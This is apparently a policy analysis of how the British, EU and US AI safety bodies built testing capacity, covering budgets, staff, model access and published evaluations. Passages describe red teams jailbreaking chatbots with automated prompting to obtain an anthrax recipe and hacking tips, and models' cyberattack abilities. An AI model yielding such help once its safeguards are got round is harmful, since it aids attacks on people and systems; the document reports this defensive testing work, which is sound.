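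Better reporting could also explain part of the apparent harm, as Ramirez suggested for commissions. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked this by drawing a random sample of 15 states and measuring how much the State Department wrote about torture in each state before and after that state ratified the convention against it. They concluded that coverage had not systematically increased. However, of the 14 sampled states that had ratified, 11 had a longer entry three years after ratification than three years before. The reports may have grown longer for every country, but the sample is too small to rule out an effect of ratification on reporting.

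### Environmental bodies and many weak causes

Studies of a single environmental agency, law or treaty often find that it achieved little. In *Greening the Globe*, Hironaka accepts many of these findings but argues that they miss how the larger change happened. Countries with closer ties to international environmental institutions tend to show improvement in deforestation, greenhouse gases, pesticide use and the production of chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer. Hironaka cites a 2005 study with Evan Schofer as one that found real effects, and as evidence that international arrangements matter more as governments develop them over time. Their 2002 study is among those showing that such arrangements encourage governments to adopt environmental policies in the first place.

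Hironaka compares the process to a swarm of bees, in which one sting is a minor irritant but many can be deadly. A ministry, a law, a campaign group and a change in consumer taste may each have a small effect in the same direction. Researchers who study these influences one at a time could miss their combined effect. Suppose ten influences each cut a pollutant by 1%. Together they cut it by nearly 10% (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90). If pollution normally varies by 3% from year to year, a study of any one influence would probably find nothing. Hironaka adds that the influences often strengthen each other, as when a campaign group uses a new law, so the combined effect can be larger than in this example.

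This approach deals with other causes partly by including scientists, the media and economic innovation in Hironaka's swarm. That is realistic, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because the failure of any one influence does not count against it. Statistical studies can test it more strictly. *Outcomes of global environmentalism* (2012) compared countries' use of chemical fertilisers and pesticides and found lower use overall in countries with closer ties to world culture, though the size of the effect depended on a country's position in the world economy.

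Slechten and Verardi (2014), in *Measuring the impact of multiple air-pollution agreements on global CO2 emissions*, followed 150 countries from 1970 to 2008 and found that each additional agreement related to acid rain that a country ratified reduced its carbon dioxide emissions. One source usually emits several pollutants, so a country that cuts one may also cut others. This result differs from the findings on human rights treaties, possibly because emissions are easier to measure than abuses that officials try to hide. Another possible explanation is that governments ratify pollution treaties when they already plan to cut emissions.

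Environmental impact assessment, the procedure that brought new specialists into the Bureau of Reclamation, has a weaker record. *Environmental Impact Assessment* reports that more than 100 other countries copied it from the United States and that, at its best, it has changed or stopped some projects and built expertise. But *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004) analysed studies of its outcomes and found that it plays a limited role in decisions about project approval and design. The paper attributes this mainly to the passive way officials connect the assessments to those decisions. The Orme Dam case was probably better than average, and means–ends decoupling may be more common.

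An AI safety institute could likewise contribute to a wider effort while having little effect alone. But improvement across the field would not show that any one institute had technical capacity.

### The capability trap

Development researchers are more pessimistic about copied structures. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked why many poor countries carry out reforms for decades while their governments remain unable to do basic work. They call this the capability trap and describe two habits that help keep countries in it.

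The first is isomorphic mimicry, a form of symbolic adoption in which an organisation copies the outward form of a successful one without its function. Once outsiders accept the copy as good enough, employees have more reason to follow the approved rules than to solve problems. Foreign donors often make this worse by paying for new laws, training sessions and organisation charts, which are easy to count.

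In the Solomon Islands, foreign assistance paid for a modern courthouse and jail that cost millions of dollars. In the first year, the courthouse was used only twice, the jail held a handful of inmates, and the backlog of 800 cases kept growing. In India, a 1996 survey of rural schools in several states found a teacher absence rate of 48%. In 2001 the government began a large national programme that increased budgets, hired and trained teachers, and improved buildings. When the researchers returned in 2008, enrolment had risen and many buildings were better, but their preliminary figure for teacher absence was still 48%.

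The second habit is premature load bearing, which means giving a new organisation work that is too complex for it too soon. When the organisation fails, governments and donors tend to offer more training or money, or to set up a separate unit with outside help. The separate unit may do well, but it often depends on resources the rest of the organisation will never have, so a series of projects can succeed while the organisation never improves.

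To show how slow progress has been, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long weak states would take to reach Singapore's level of capability. They started with a country's score in 2008 and assumed that it had no capability at all at independence. Dividing the gain by the number of years since independence gives an average yearly pace. Dividing the remaining gap by that pace gives the time still needed:

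years needed = years since independence × (remaining gap ÷ progress so far).

They illustrate this with Myanmar, on a scale where Somalia scores 1 and Singapore scores 10. Myanmar scored 2.5 in 2008, so it had gained 1.5 points in the 60 years since independence, or 0.025 points a year. At that rate, closing the remaining 7.5-point gap with Singapore would take 300 years.

Pritchett and colleagues did this with three indexes and averaged the results. The 15 weakest countries would need 672 years on average, and the next 15 would need 209. They also made estimates using the pace of change since 1985. Nearly all of the 30 countries with the lowest scores for bureaucratic quality had gotten worse, so at their own pace they would never catch up. At the average pace of all countries, they would need between 314 and 503 years.

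These figures are best read as a sign that progress is very slow. The formula assumes zero capability at independence, which overstates the progress of any country that started with some. The results are also very sensitive to small differences in a low score. If Myanmar had scored 3 instead of 2.5, the result would have been 210 years, and at 2 it would have been 480. The other two indexes gave 500 and 750 years for Myanmar. Governments also may not improve in a straight line.

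The calculation also doesn't show what caused the slow progress. Mimicry could explain it, but so could war, poverty or bad leadership, and Pritchett and colleagues acknowledge that countries fail for many deep reasons. Their evidence for mimicry comes mostly from individual cases, so despite the large numbers, it is closer to the case studies of single organisations.

Applying these estimates of centuries to a small technical office is also risky, because they describe whole states. The examples involve work such as teaching, which depends on millions of daily interactions, whereas a few dozen people can test an AI model. Pritchett and colleagues accept that copying is sensible where one technical solution works everywhere, as with vaccines. An institute that copies a sound test procedure may therefore gain something useful, even if copying another institute's name and organisation chart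 achieves nothing.

### Three years against several decades

The periods in these studies are far longer than the life of any AI safety institute.

| Study | What it followed | Period | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole and Ramirez | Human rights institutions | 1981–2004 | Physical abuses fell about five years after founding |
| Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui | Human rights treaties | 1976–1999 | Ratification alone did not help, but ties to outside organisations did |
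| Slechten and Verardi | Air-pollution treaties | 1970–2008 | Each treaty ratified reduced carbon dioxide emissions |
| Pritchett and colleagues | Capability of whole states | Independence to 2008 | The weakest states improved very slowly |

The British and American institutes, the oldest, turned three in November 2026. In late 2028 they will turn five, the age at which human rights commissions began to show results. Germany's institute will turn five in 2031. It is too early to call any of them a failure on the grounds that AI has not become measurably safer. Surviving for five years is also not enough reason to expect improvement, because governments agree much less about what an AI test should measure than about torture, and an institute whose mandate changes every few years may never become more effective with age.

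Technical capacity should appear sooner than its effects. Indonesia's commissioners had to start identifying prisoners before their work could reduce abuses. Similarly, an institute has to hire evaluators and run tests before a developer can respond to the results. If an institute has had no visible effect on developers after three years, that is only weak evidence of failure. Having no evaluators or tests by then is a bad sign, especially if the government promised both at the start.

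Three years is also too short to project a trend. An institute that has hired six evaluators in three years and needs 30 would take another 3 × (24 ÷ 6) = 12 years to get there, by the method Pritchett and colleagues used. If it hired three more the following week, the estimate would drop to 3 × (21 ÷ 9) = 7 years. One round of hiring changes the forecast by five years, so it is more useful to ask whether the institute has the budget and authority to keep hiring.

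Outside partners could encourage an institute to build real capacity or to remain symbolic. Activists helped to improve human rights by publicising what governments did to their citizens, while the donors in Pritchett and colleagues' account rewarded new structures and gave little attention to whether they worked. An international network could have either effect, depending on whether its members ask to see an institute's test results or only expect it to attend.

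## How did the British and EU bodies build their capacity?

The British institute and the EU AI Office both had real means from the start. Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce of specialists before it announced an institute, and the EU set up its Office to enforce the AI Act. Both bodies have grown since, but their growth isn't an example of a symbolic body gaining real capacity, so they are more useful as comparison cases. Britain's record gives an idea of how much money and time it takes to build a testing team when a government wants one. The EU's record offers some evidence on whether a legal duty to supervise AI models brings in people who can test them.

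### How Britain hired its testers

The British institute grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and recalled that the pace of AI progress had surprised even them. The technology investor Ian Hogarth co-founded the institute and now chairs it. He sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to possibly $900 billion in 2026.

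To attract people from such companies, the institute pays more than the civil service normally does for technical work. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. Even so, The New York Times reports that many recruits gave up packages worth millions for what some called a government "tour of duty". Geoffrey Irving, an early recruit who had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, became the institute's chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he encouraged other technical people to follow.

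It is harder to say how many of the staff run tests. The AI Security Institute had dozens of researchers in 2024, and its parent department, DSIT (2026), reported more than 100 technical staff by March 2026. In May 2026 The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees of all kinds, so at least one of the last two figures is imprecise. The institute's homepage still listed "over 100 technical staff" in October, but that figure is only a minimum, so it doesn't show whether the team grew during the year.

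These figures don't separate evaluators from other technical staff. The total includes researchers who study how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and presumably engineers who maintain software and servers. If only half of the technical staff were evaluators, the institute would still have about 50, enough to run tests regularly and repeat them on new models.

The budget is also uncertain, though clearly large for this field. The New York Times puts the government's backing at £360 million but does not give the period. CSIS estimated in October 2024 that the institute had about £50 million a year, according to veda.ng. At that rate £360 million would last about seven years, so one guess is that the larger figure covers 2023 to 2030, which would make the two consistent.

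Outsiders know least about the institute's computing power. Its homepage mentions "substantial" computing resources without giving an amount. In July 2025 the government launched Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol. DSIT lists it alongside the institute's work among the year's achievements in AI, but that does not show that the institute has a guaranteed share of the machine. The institute has tested large open-weight models, so it must have access to computing power, but it could be renting it.

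The British institute's software is easier to check, because anyone can download Inspect, its open-source program for running evaluations. An evaluator writes the tasks and scoring rules as code, runs them on one model after another, and keeps a log of each run for colleagues to examine. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point, but it is describing its own product. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including in the United States. Testers elsewhere have little reason to adopt a tool that does not work, so their use of Inspect is better evidence of technical skill than the staff total.

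The institute kept building its capacity after 14 February 2025, when it replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security". According to veda.ng, its emphasis shifted towards cyberattacks, biological threats and national capability, but the staff stayed. The institute also kept a team working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. That team ran a £30 million programme called the Alignment Project, according to Resolution, a nonprofit that some of the team's members later founded.

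### What the tests found, and what developers did about it

The institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the report draws on two years of testing. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), from the technology trade association techUK, puts the total at more than 30 models tested since November 2023, or a little over one a month. DSIT repeats the figure of 30 in its annual report, where readers could easily mistake it for one year's total.

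The results show that models improved rapidly. In 2023 they succeeded at under 9% of the cybersecurity tasks that the institute rates as apprentice level, and in 2025 at around 50%, the news site DIGIT reported. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time, which can require up to ten years of experience. Models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40% over two years. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without human direction doubled roughly every eight months.

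Such comparisons depend on repeated tests, so the report is good evidence of capacity. It is less useful for judging individual models because the institute aggregated its results to show general trends.

The institute found that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had about the same cyber ability as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In spring 2026 it reported that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much quicker at completing a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take a skilled human about 20 hours. It has also published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

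The institute's red team attacks the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. New York Times reporters watched four of the institute's experts work on a chatbot that had refused to explain how to make anthrax. The experts used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. The red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. The institute has found major gaps in every leading model it has tested.

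The institute passes these findings on to the developers. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, told the newspaper that the companies try to fix the problems and then report back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, citing the department's annual report, write that testing before release has found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers seem to make changes in response, though most of the evidence comes from the institute and its own department.

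It is less clear whether the changes make models much safer. After more than two years of such reports, the institute could still break every leading model. The fixes may have blocked particular attacks without removing the general weakness, or the safeguards may have improved while the attackers improved faster. A record of how many hours the same team needed to break each successive model would help distinguish these explanations, if the team's methods stayed roughly constant.

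Larger decisions seem to have stayed with the companies. According to veda.ng, no institute had forced a Western developer to delay a leading model by August 2026. DSIT's reporting also makes the institute's effect hard to judge. Its annual report places the institute under the outcome "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is the percentage of adults who report potentially harmful online content or behaviour in a four-week period. That percentage could change substantially for reasons unrelated to the institute. DSIT's reporting on the institute itself mostly covers activity, such as models tested and staff hired, much like Meyer and Rowan's example of a hospital that counts treatments rather than cures.

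### Seventeen days without early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in computer networks. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 but did not give it to the institute. The company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

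On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted the Claude launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

Two days later, Politico reported the reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure first, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with how quickly the British institute received Mythos in April, unless American officials had already finished testing it.

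On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the White House had changed its mind about Britain's testing of AI models. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the newspaper's report that Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the change. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives immediately answered requests for comment, but by mid-November Cavanaugh and Camilleri were treating the return of access as settled.

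The interruption lasted 17 days if measured between the two newspaper reports, but the institute probably went without early access for longer, since Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico published anything. If the institute missed the models launched on 22 September, it could still test them later as any customer could, but it had lost the chance to report a problem before the public started using them.

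The institute kept the same evaluators and software throughout, and could still test open-weight models and anything already on sale. But it lost access to other models, an input it had never controlled. DSIT had reported in July that the institute had access agreements with the major developers, but those agreements did not prevent the interruption two months later. The department does not seem to have anticipated it. The ten principal risks on its register at the end of March 2026 did not include losing access to models. The closest was geopolitical change, which the department described only as a threat to economic growth.

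Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the British institute would need new legislation to compel a company to hand over a model. A developer that shares a model voluntarily can stop at any time, for its own reasons or because its government asks, and the institute cannot penalise it or take it to court. When companies did stop, the institute had to wait for a minister to persuade the White House. Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop, whereas Stan and Kelly describe a request. If it was only a request, Anthropic withdrew from the British tests voluntarily, just as it had agreed to them.

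The institute needs developers to invite it to test their models, which gives it a motive to be tactful and may also affect what it publishes. It keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. There are good reasons to do this when the research concerns weapons, and these accounts contain no evidence that the institute has softened a finding to please a developer. But outsiders cannot check how much the need for goodwill affects what it publishes.

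In September 2026 Anthropic faced no penalty under British law for withholding a model. Parliament could change that by giving the institute a legal right to test models. It could, for example, forbid a company to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, and fine any company that broke the rule. Such a law could not make an American company defy its own government, and the company might respond by launching later in Britain or not at all, but it would lose British customers in the meantime.

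### New money and the loss of senior staff

Less than two weeks after access returned, the government announced an extra £120 million for the institute. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) includes it in a package of about £600 million, mostly for defence against AI-related threats to health and security. If the money comes on top of the earlier £360 million, it raises the institute's total by a third. The announcement, as reported, did not say how many years the money covers. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, Narayan justified the package by saying that Britain needed the means to protect its people as AI becomes more powerful. Reuters notes that Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the year before, about 75 times the institute's new funding.

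Even an institute with this much funding has trouble keeping senior researchers. During 2026 Irving left to start Resolution with Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of the institute's alignment team, and more of the institute's researchers followed. Resolution is based mainly in Berkeley, California, and plans to employ between 40 and 80 people within two years. It pays well above the norm for nonprofits and universities, but less than the leading AI companies once equity is counted, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. At October's exchange rate, the grant was worth almost exactly as much as the £120 million the government was adding to the institute's budget.

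Resolution works mainly on alignment theory, so its founders' departure probably hurt the institute's research more than its testing. The loss of Jade Leung as chief technology officer may matter more for evaluations. She had helped to build the technical programme, and gave up the full-time post at the end of September for personal reasons. She stays on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford University.

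The directors have changed as well. Beaumont (2025) wrote *Our 2025 year in review* after only a few months as director. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026 and shared the role with Nate Burnikell by November. An institute that recruits people for tours of duty should expect turnover, and with more than 100 technical staff it can absorb some. It would be more worrying if the posts of chief scientist and chief technology officer stayed empty, or if the tests became less frequent.

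On 29 November the new directors sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a four-page letter, and he read from it to a committee of MPs the next day. Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reproduces passages in which they warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. They stressed how uncertain they were, but believed that AI could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof these methods would work on more powerful systems.

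Burnham then set out four principles for international talks: human control, openness about risks, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Independent experts would check how well developers manage risks, possibly from inside the companies. If that became law, it would partly fix the weakness that became clear in September.

The institute certainly has influence, since a prime minister quoted it on a major change of policy. But its technical work does not seem to be the only reason for the change. Burnham had been preparing the new position before the letter arrived, and told the committee that it also came from conversations with AI companies and other leaders. The principles are a starting point for negotiation and do not yet oblige developers to do anything.

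### Did the EU's legal powers bring evaluators?

The EU AI Office has the legal right that the British institute lacks. It supervises general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The AI Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, but the Office could not penalise companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. According to veda.ng, the Office can now evaluate a model, demand technical documents, carry out inspections, order a company to correct a problem, restrict a model's release and impose fines. Companies that release open-weight models are not automatically exempt, because the Act's exemption for free and open models is narrow and does not cover those that pose a systemic risk.

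The Office had more than 125 employees in August 2026, so it may be larger than the British institute. But only one of its six units deals with AI safety. If the units were equal in size, the safety unit would have roughly 20 people, and some of them would be managers or policy staff. The Office's total headcount is therefore a poor guide to how many evaluators it has.

When its new powers took effect, the Office was recruiting about 40 contract staff for enforcement, with applications due by 8 September 2026. If it fills every post, its workforce will grow by nearly a third. The Office received its powers before it had all the staff it wanted to use them, which suggests that the law created a need for staff, as the American environmental law did at the Bureau of Reclamation.

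Enforcement staff do not necessarily have the skills to evaluate models. A regulator can do much of its work with lawyers and inspectors who request a company's documents and check that it has followed the required procedures. They might confirm that a developer tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons without being able to repeat the test themselves. This would still be supervision, but the Office would depend on the companies' own results. It could also pay outside experts to run tests, but it would still need a few people who can specify the tests and judge their quality.

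So far there is little sign that the Office itself has done any testing. An August review of the institutes' output on the blog veda.ng lists the Office's first week of enforcement but mentions no evaluation of a named model. The list may be incomplete, and the Office might keep an investigation confidential until it reaches a decision. The review also came out within weeks of the Office gaining its new powers, which is too soon to expect a finished case.

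So far, the legal duty has brought the Office staff posts, but outsiders cannot tell how many will go to people who can test a model. This should become clearer when the Office first uses its power to evaluate a model, particularly if the developer disputes the result and the Office has to defend its method.

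## Did the US institute gain or lose capacity after its founding?

The American institute has far less money than the British one and none of the EU AI Office's legal powers. Congress gave it about $10 million in 2024 and about the same in 2026. Even so, it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A month later, White House officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its results.

### From the first agreements to a new name

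The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024, and the first $10 million followed in March, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an unsigned wiki page. CFG listed the same sum under 2024/25, although March 2024 falls in US fiscal year 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024.

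The institute made its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. On 18 December, when the American institute was 13 months old, UK AISI announced that the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. The British team may have done much of the work, so the test is better evidence that the American institute had access to the model than that it had technical skill of its own. Still, it suggests that the institute was more than a symbol in its first full year.

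In February 2025, the month after President Trump took office, the institute signed a research agreement with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. In June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and directed it towards national security risks and foreign AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, notes that the administration's AI Action Plan, published in July, recommended a long list of further tasks for the centre, such as developing evaluations and monitoring AI progress. The plan does not legally require the centre to do them.

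By March 2026 the centre's priorities had moved well away from safety in the sense used at the Bletchley summit. NIST (2026) listed five focus areas: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its use abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

### What Congress gave and what NIST asked for

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $28 million. Most of the differences come from mixing up requests, appropriations and loans.

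For fiscal 2026, the statement accompanying the appropriations act set aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research and "up to" $10 million for the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ, a budget news service. A letter from Members of the U.S. House (2026) confirms that the $10 million is part of the $55 million. NIST's own figures are each $1 million higher. *NIST Budget Update*, a June briefing by Gates and Szakal (2026), gives the centre's current funding as $11.0 million, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts all of the agency's AI work at $56.0 million. The extra $1 million may be the same money in both figures.

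IFP also counts a $10 million loan to the centre from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology. The loan is spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026 and brings IFP's estimate of the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million. It is for building evaluation tools and testing models, so it adds to capacity, but only for two years.

For fiscal 2027, Gates and Szakal gave the request as $28.0 million, while IFP put it at $27 million. NIST's submission explains the gap, because it lists a programme increase of $16.053 million and an inflation adjustment of $0.947 million:

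$11.0 million + $16.053 million + $0.947 million = $28.0 million.

IFP left out the inflation adjustment, which NIST calculated on its whole $56 million AI programme. The centre's proportional share of that adjustment would be about $0.2 million, but the briefing assigns it the full amount. The $28.0 million is still the better figure to quote because NIST's budget office gave it for the centre specifically.

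In the ledger below, a dash marks a figure that these documents do not give for the centre itself.

| Fiscal year | Requested | Appropriated or lent | Spent | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | — | $10 million | — | — |
| 2025 | — | Part of the $10 million loan; appropriation — | — | — |
| 2026 | — | Up to $10 million (NIST counts $11.0 million), plus the rest of the loan | — | 93 across all of NIST's AI work |
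| 2027 | $28.0 million | Not settled by June 2026 | — | 34 more requested |

The spending column is empty, and the other figures are a poor substitute. In fiscal 2025, NIST committed $138.6 million, or about 90%, of the $154.1 million that Congress had appropriated for AI, quantum science and biotechnology combined. It could carry some of the rest into the next year. The June briefing also listed NIST's fiscal 2026 spending plan as still under executive branch review, with less than four months of the fiscal year left.

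The 2027 request is only a plan, but it shows that the administration wanted the centre to grow. The administration asked for $831.9 million for the whole agency in NIST's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a cut of about $628 million, but Congress appropriated $1.85 billion. The 2027 request again proposed deep cuts, including $29.5 million from quantum science, and the AI increase was its only programme increase. The money does not seem to have arrived by the start of fiscal 2027. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published five weeks into that year, still gave the centre's budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

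### How many people that pays for

Staff numbers are even harder to find than spending. The 93 posts in the ledger cover all of NIST's AI work, much of which takes place in its Information Technology Laboratory, outside the centre. NIST expected those posts to provide the equivalent of 82 full-time employees in fiscal 2026.

The budget gives a rough idea of how many people the centre can employ. NIST asked for $16.053 million to add 34 posts, or about $472,000 each including everything that goes with a post. IFP's cost model starts from $350,000 for a technical employee's salary and benefits. It adds 10% for overheads, then another 18% for contracts and computing power:

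$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000.

At either rate, $11 million would pay for 23 or 24 people. The loan might pay for more, and other agencies could lend staff. Some of the 24 would be managers and policy staff, so the centre probably has fewer than 24 evaluators on its regular budget. The British institute has about 100 technical staff. With $28 million, the centre could employ about 60 people.

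An $11 million budget divided in IFP's proportions would include about $750,000 for computing power. That would pay for many test runs through developers' interfaces, but not for a large cluster of chips. IFP thinks the centre needs $26 million a year for a minimal version of its assigned work and $84 million to do all of it. IFP is arguing for a bigger budget, and its staffing estimates come partly from conversations with evaluation organisations, so the higher figure is best read as the cost of an ambitious plan.

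The centre certainly lost people in 2025 and 2026, but it is unclear how many. The Associated Press mentions departures without giving numbers. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) says DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting programme, "gutted" American security teams, a broader group than the centre. Posts in NIST's main research account fell 8%, from 2,675 in fiscal 2025 to 2,450 in 2026. However, staff in 2025 worked the equivalent of only 2,218 full-time jobs, so NIST may have cut many posts that were already empty. The part of the account that includes AI lost 12 of its 385 posts, about 3%. On these figures, NIST protected its AI work better than most of its research, though the agency's totals would not show whether a small team had lost its best evaluators.

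### What the centre has tested

The centre has tested models from American developers before release, but the assessments it published in 2026 named Chinese models that were already public. The table lists its main tests and benchmarks since the start of 2026 and the total it announced that May.

| Test | Date | Was the model public? | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 evaluations, individual models unnamed | Total announced 5 May 2026 | Some were, and some remained unreleased | The centre, sometimes with other agencies |
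| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Yes, with open weights | The centre |
| GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Published 17 July 2026 | Yes, with open weights | The centre |
| Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI | Published 23 July 2026 | Yes, with the weights due days later | The centre and the British institute |
| About 30 leading models on DualChem, a chemistry benchmark | Published 28 October 2026 | Individual models unnamed | Scale AI |

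The total of 40 comes from NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It counts evaluations, several of which may concern the same model, so it does not mean that the US institute had tested more models than the British institute, which had tested 30. Developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to the announcement.

The centre's work on Chinese models is easier to judge. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the centre finished its assessment 22 days later. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's overall ability as similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its performance on cyber tasks as similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive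 biology questions than American models' safeguards did. The model seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models, but the centre added that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards anyway.

The centre compares models by combining results from many tasks on a single scale, where 400 more points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. If a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, and a model 400 points stronger would have odds of 10 to 1, a success rate of about 91%. Maintaining this scale requires evaluators to run comparable tests on one model after another, so it is good evidence that the centre can repeat its work.

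Testing Kimi K3 took even less time. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after the model's release. One test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated 32-step attack that the British institute had used that spring, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

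The evaluators ran the American models with safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do, so at least one of the two institutes still had special access. The results also had limits. Carnegie Mellon University developed the public benchmark, and the simulated network had no defenders. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on the browser test, so it is less certain than the other models' ratings.

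DualChem is weaker evidence of the centre's own skill. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 chemistry questions that could serve good or harmful purposes. It was the first benchmark produced under the February 2025 agreement, and it came 20 months later. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and one of Scale's researchers worked with the centre on the questions, but Scale evaluated the 30 or so models itself. The models answered about half the questions correctly, and usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. The centre now has a test that models have not seen in training. It will gain capacity if its own staff can run and revise the test without Scale.

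### More access, then less freedom to publish

The centre's access to models grew in spring 2026. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of developers with announced agreements from two to five. It also renegotiated the older agreements to fit its new mission. All the agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other agencies can take part. The announcement did not mention new staff or computing power.

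By then the centre was on about its third head of the year. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that observers attributed this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. It also reports that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the three new agreements. The removal suggests that officials disagreed about the centre's role, though it would not in itself cancel the agreements. Bennet's (2026) *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

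On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that gave other agencies the leading role in some of the most sensitive testing. The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the NSA's director decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models", and NIST's director is only one of the officials the NSA's director consults. Developers can choose to give the government access up to 30 days before a wider release. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing, according to Gizmodo's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

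The *Journal* also reported on 9 June that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to stop publishing its test reports. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, asking for publication to resume (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Budd praised the centre for publicly comparing leading Chinese models with American ones.

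The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 both came out in July, after the reported order, so either the order exempted Chinese models or the administration relaxed it for a time. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research. The centre still issues guidance. For example, NIST recently announced a draft on how to measure the help that AI gives to a user, and it is accepting public comments until February 2027. Such guidance draws on evaluators' experience, but outsiders cannot learn from it what a particular model can do.

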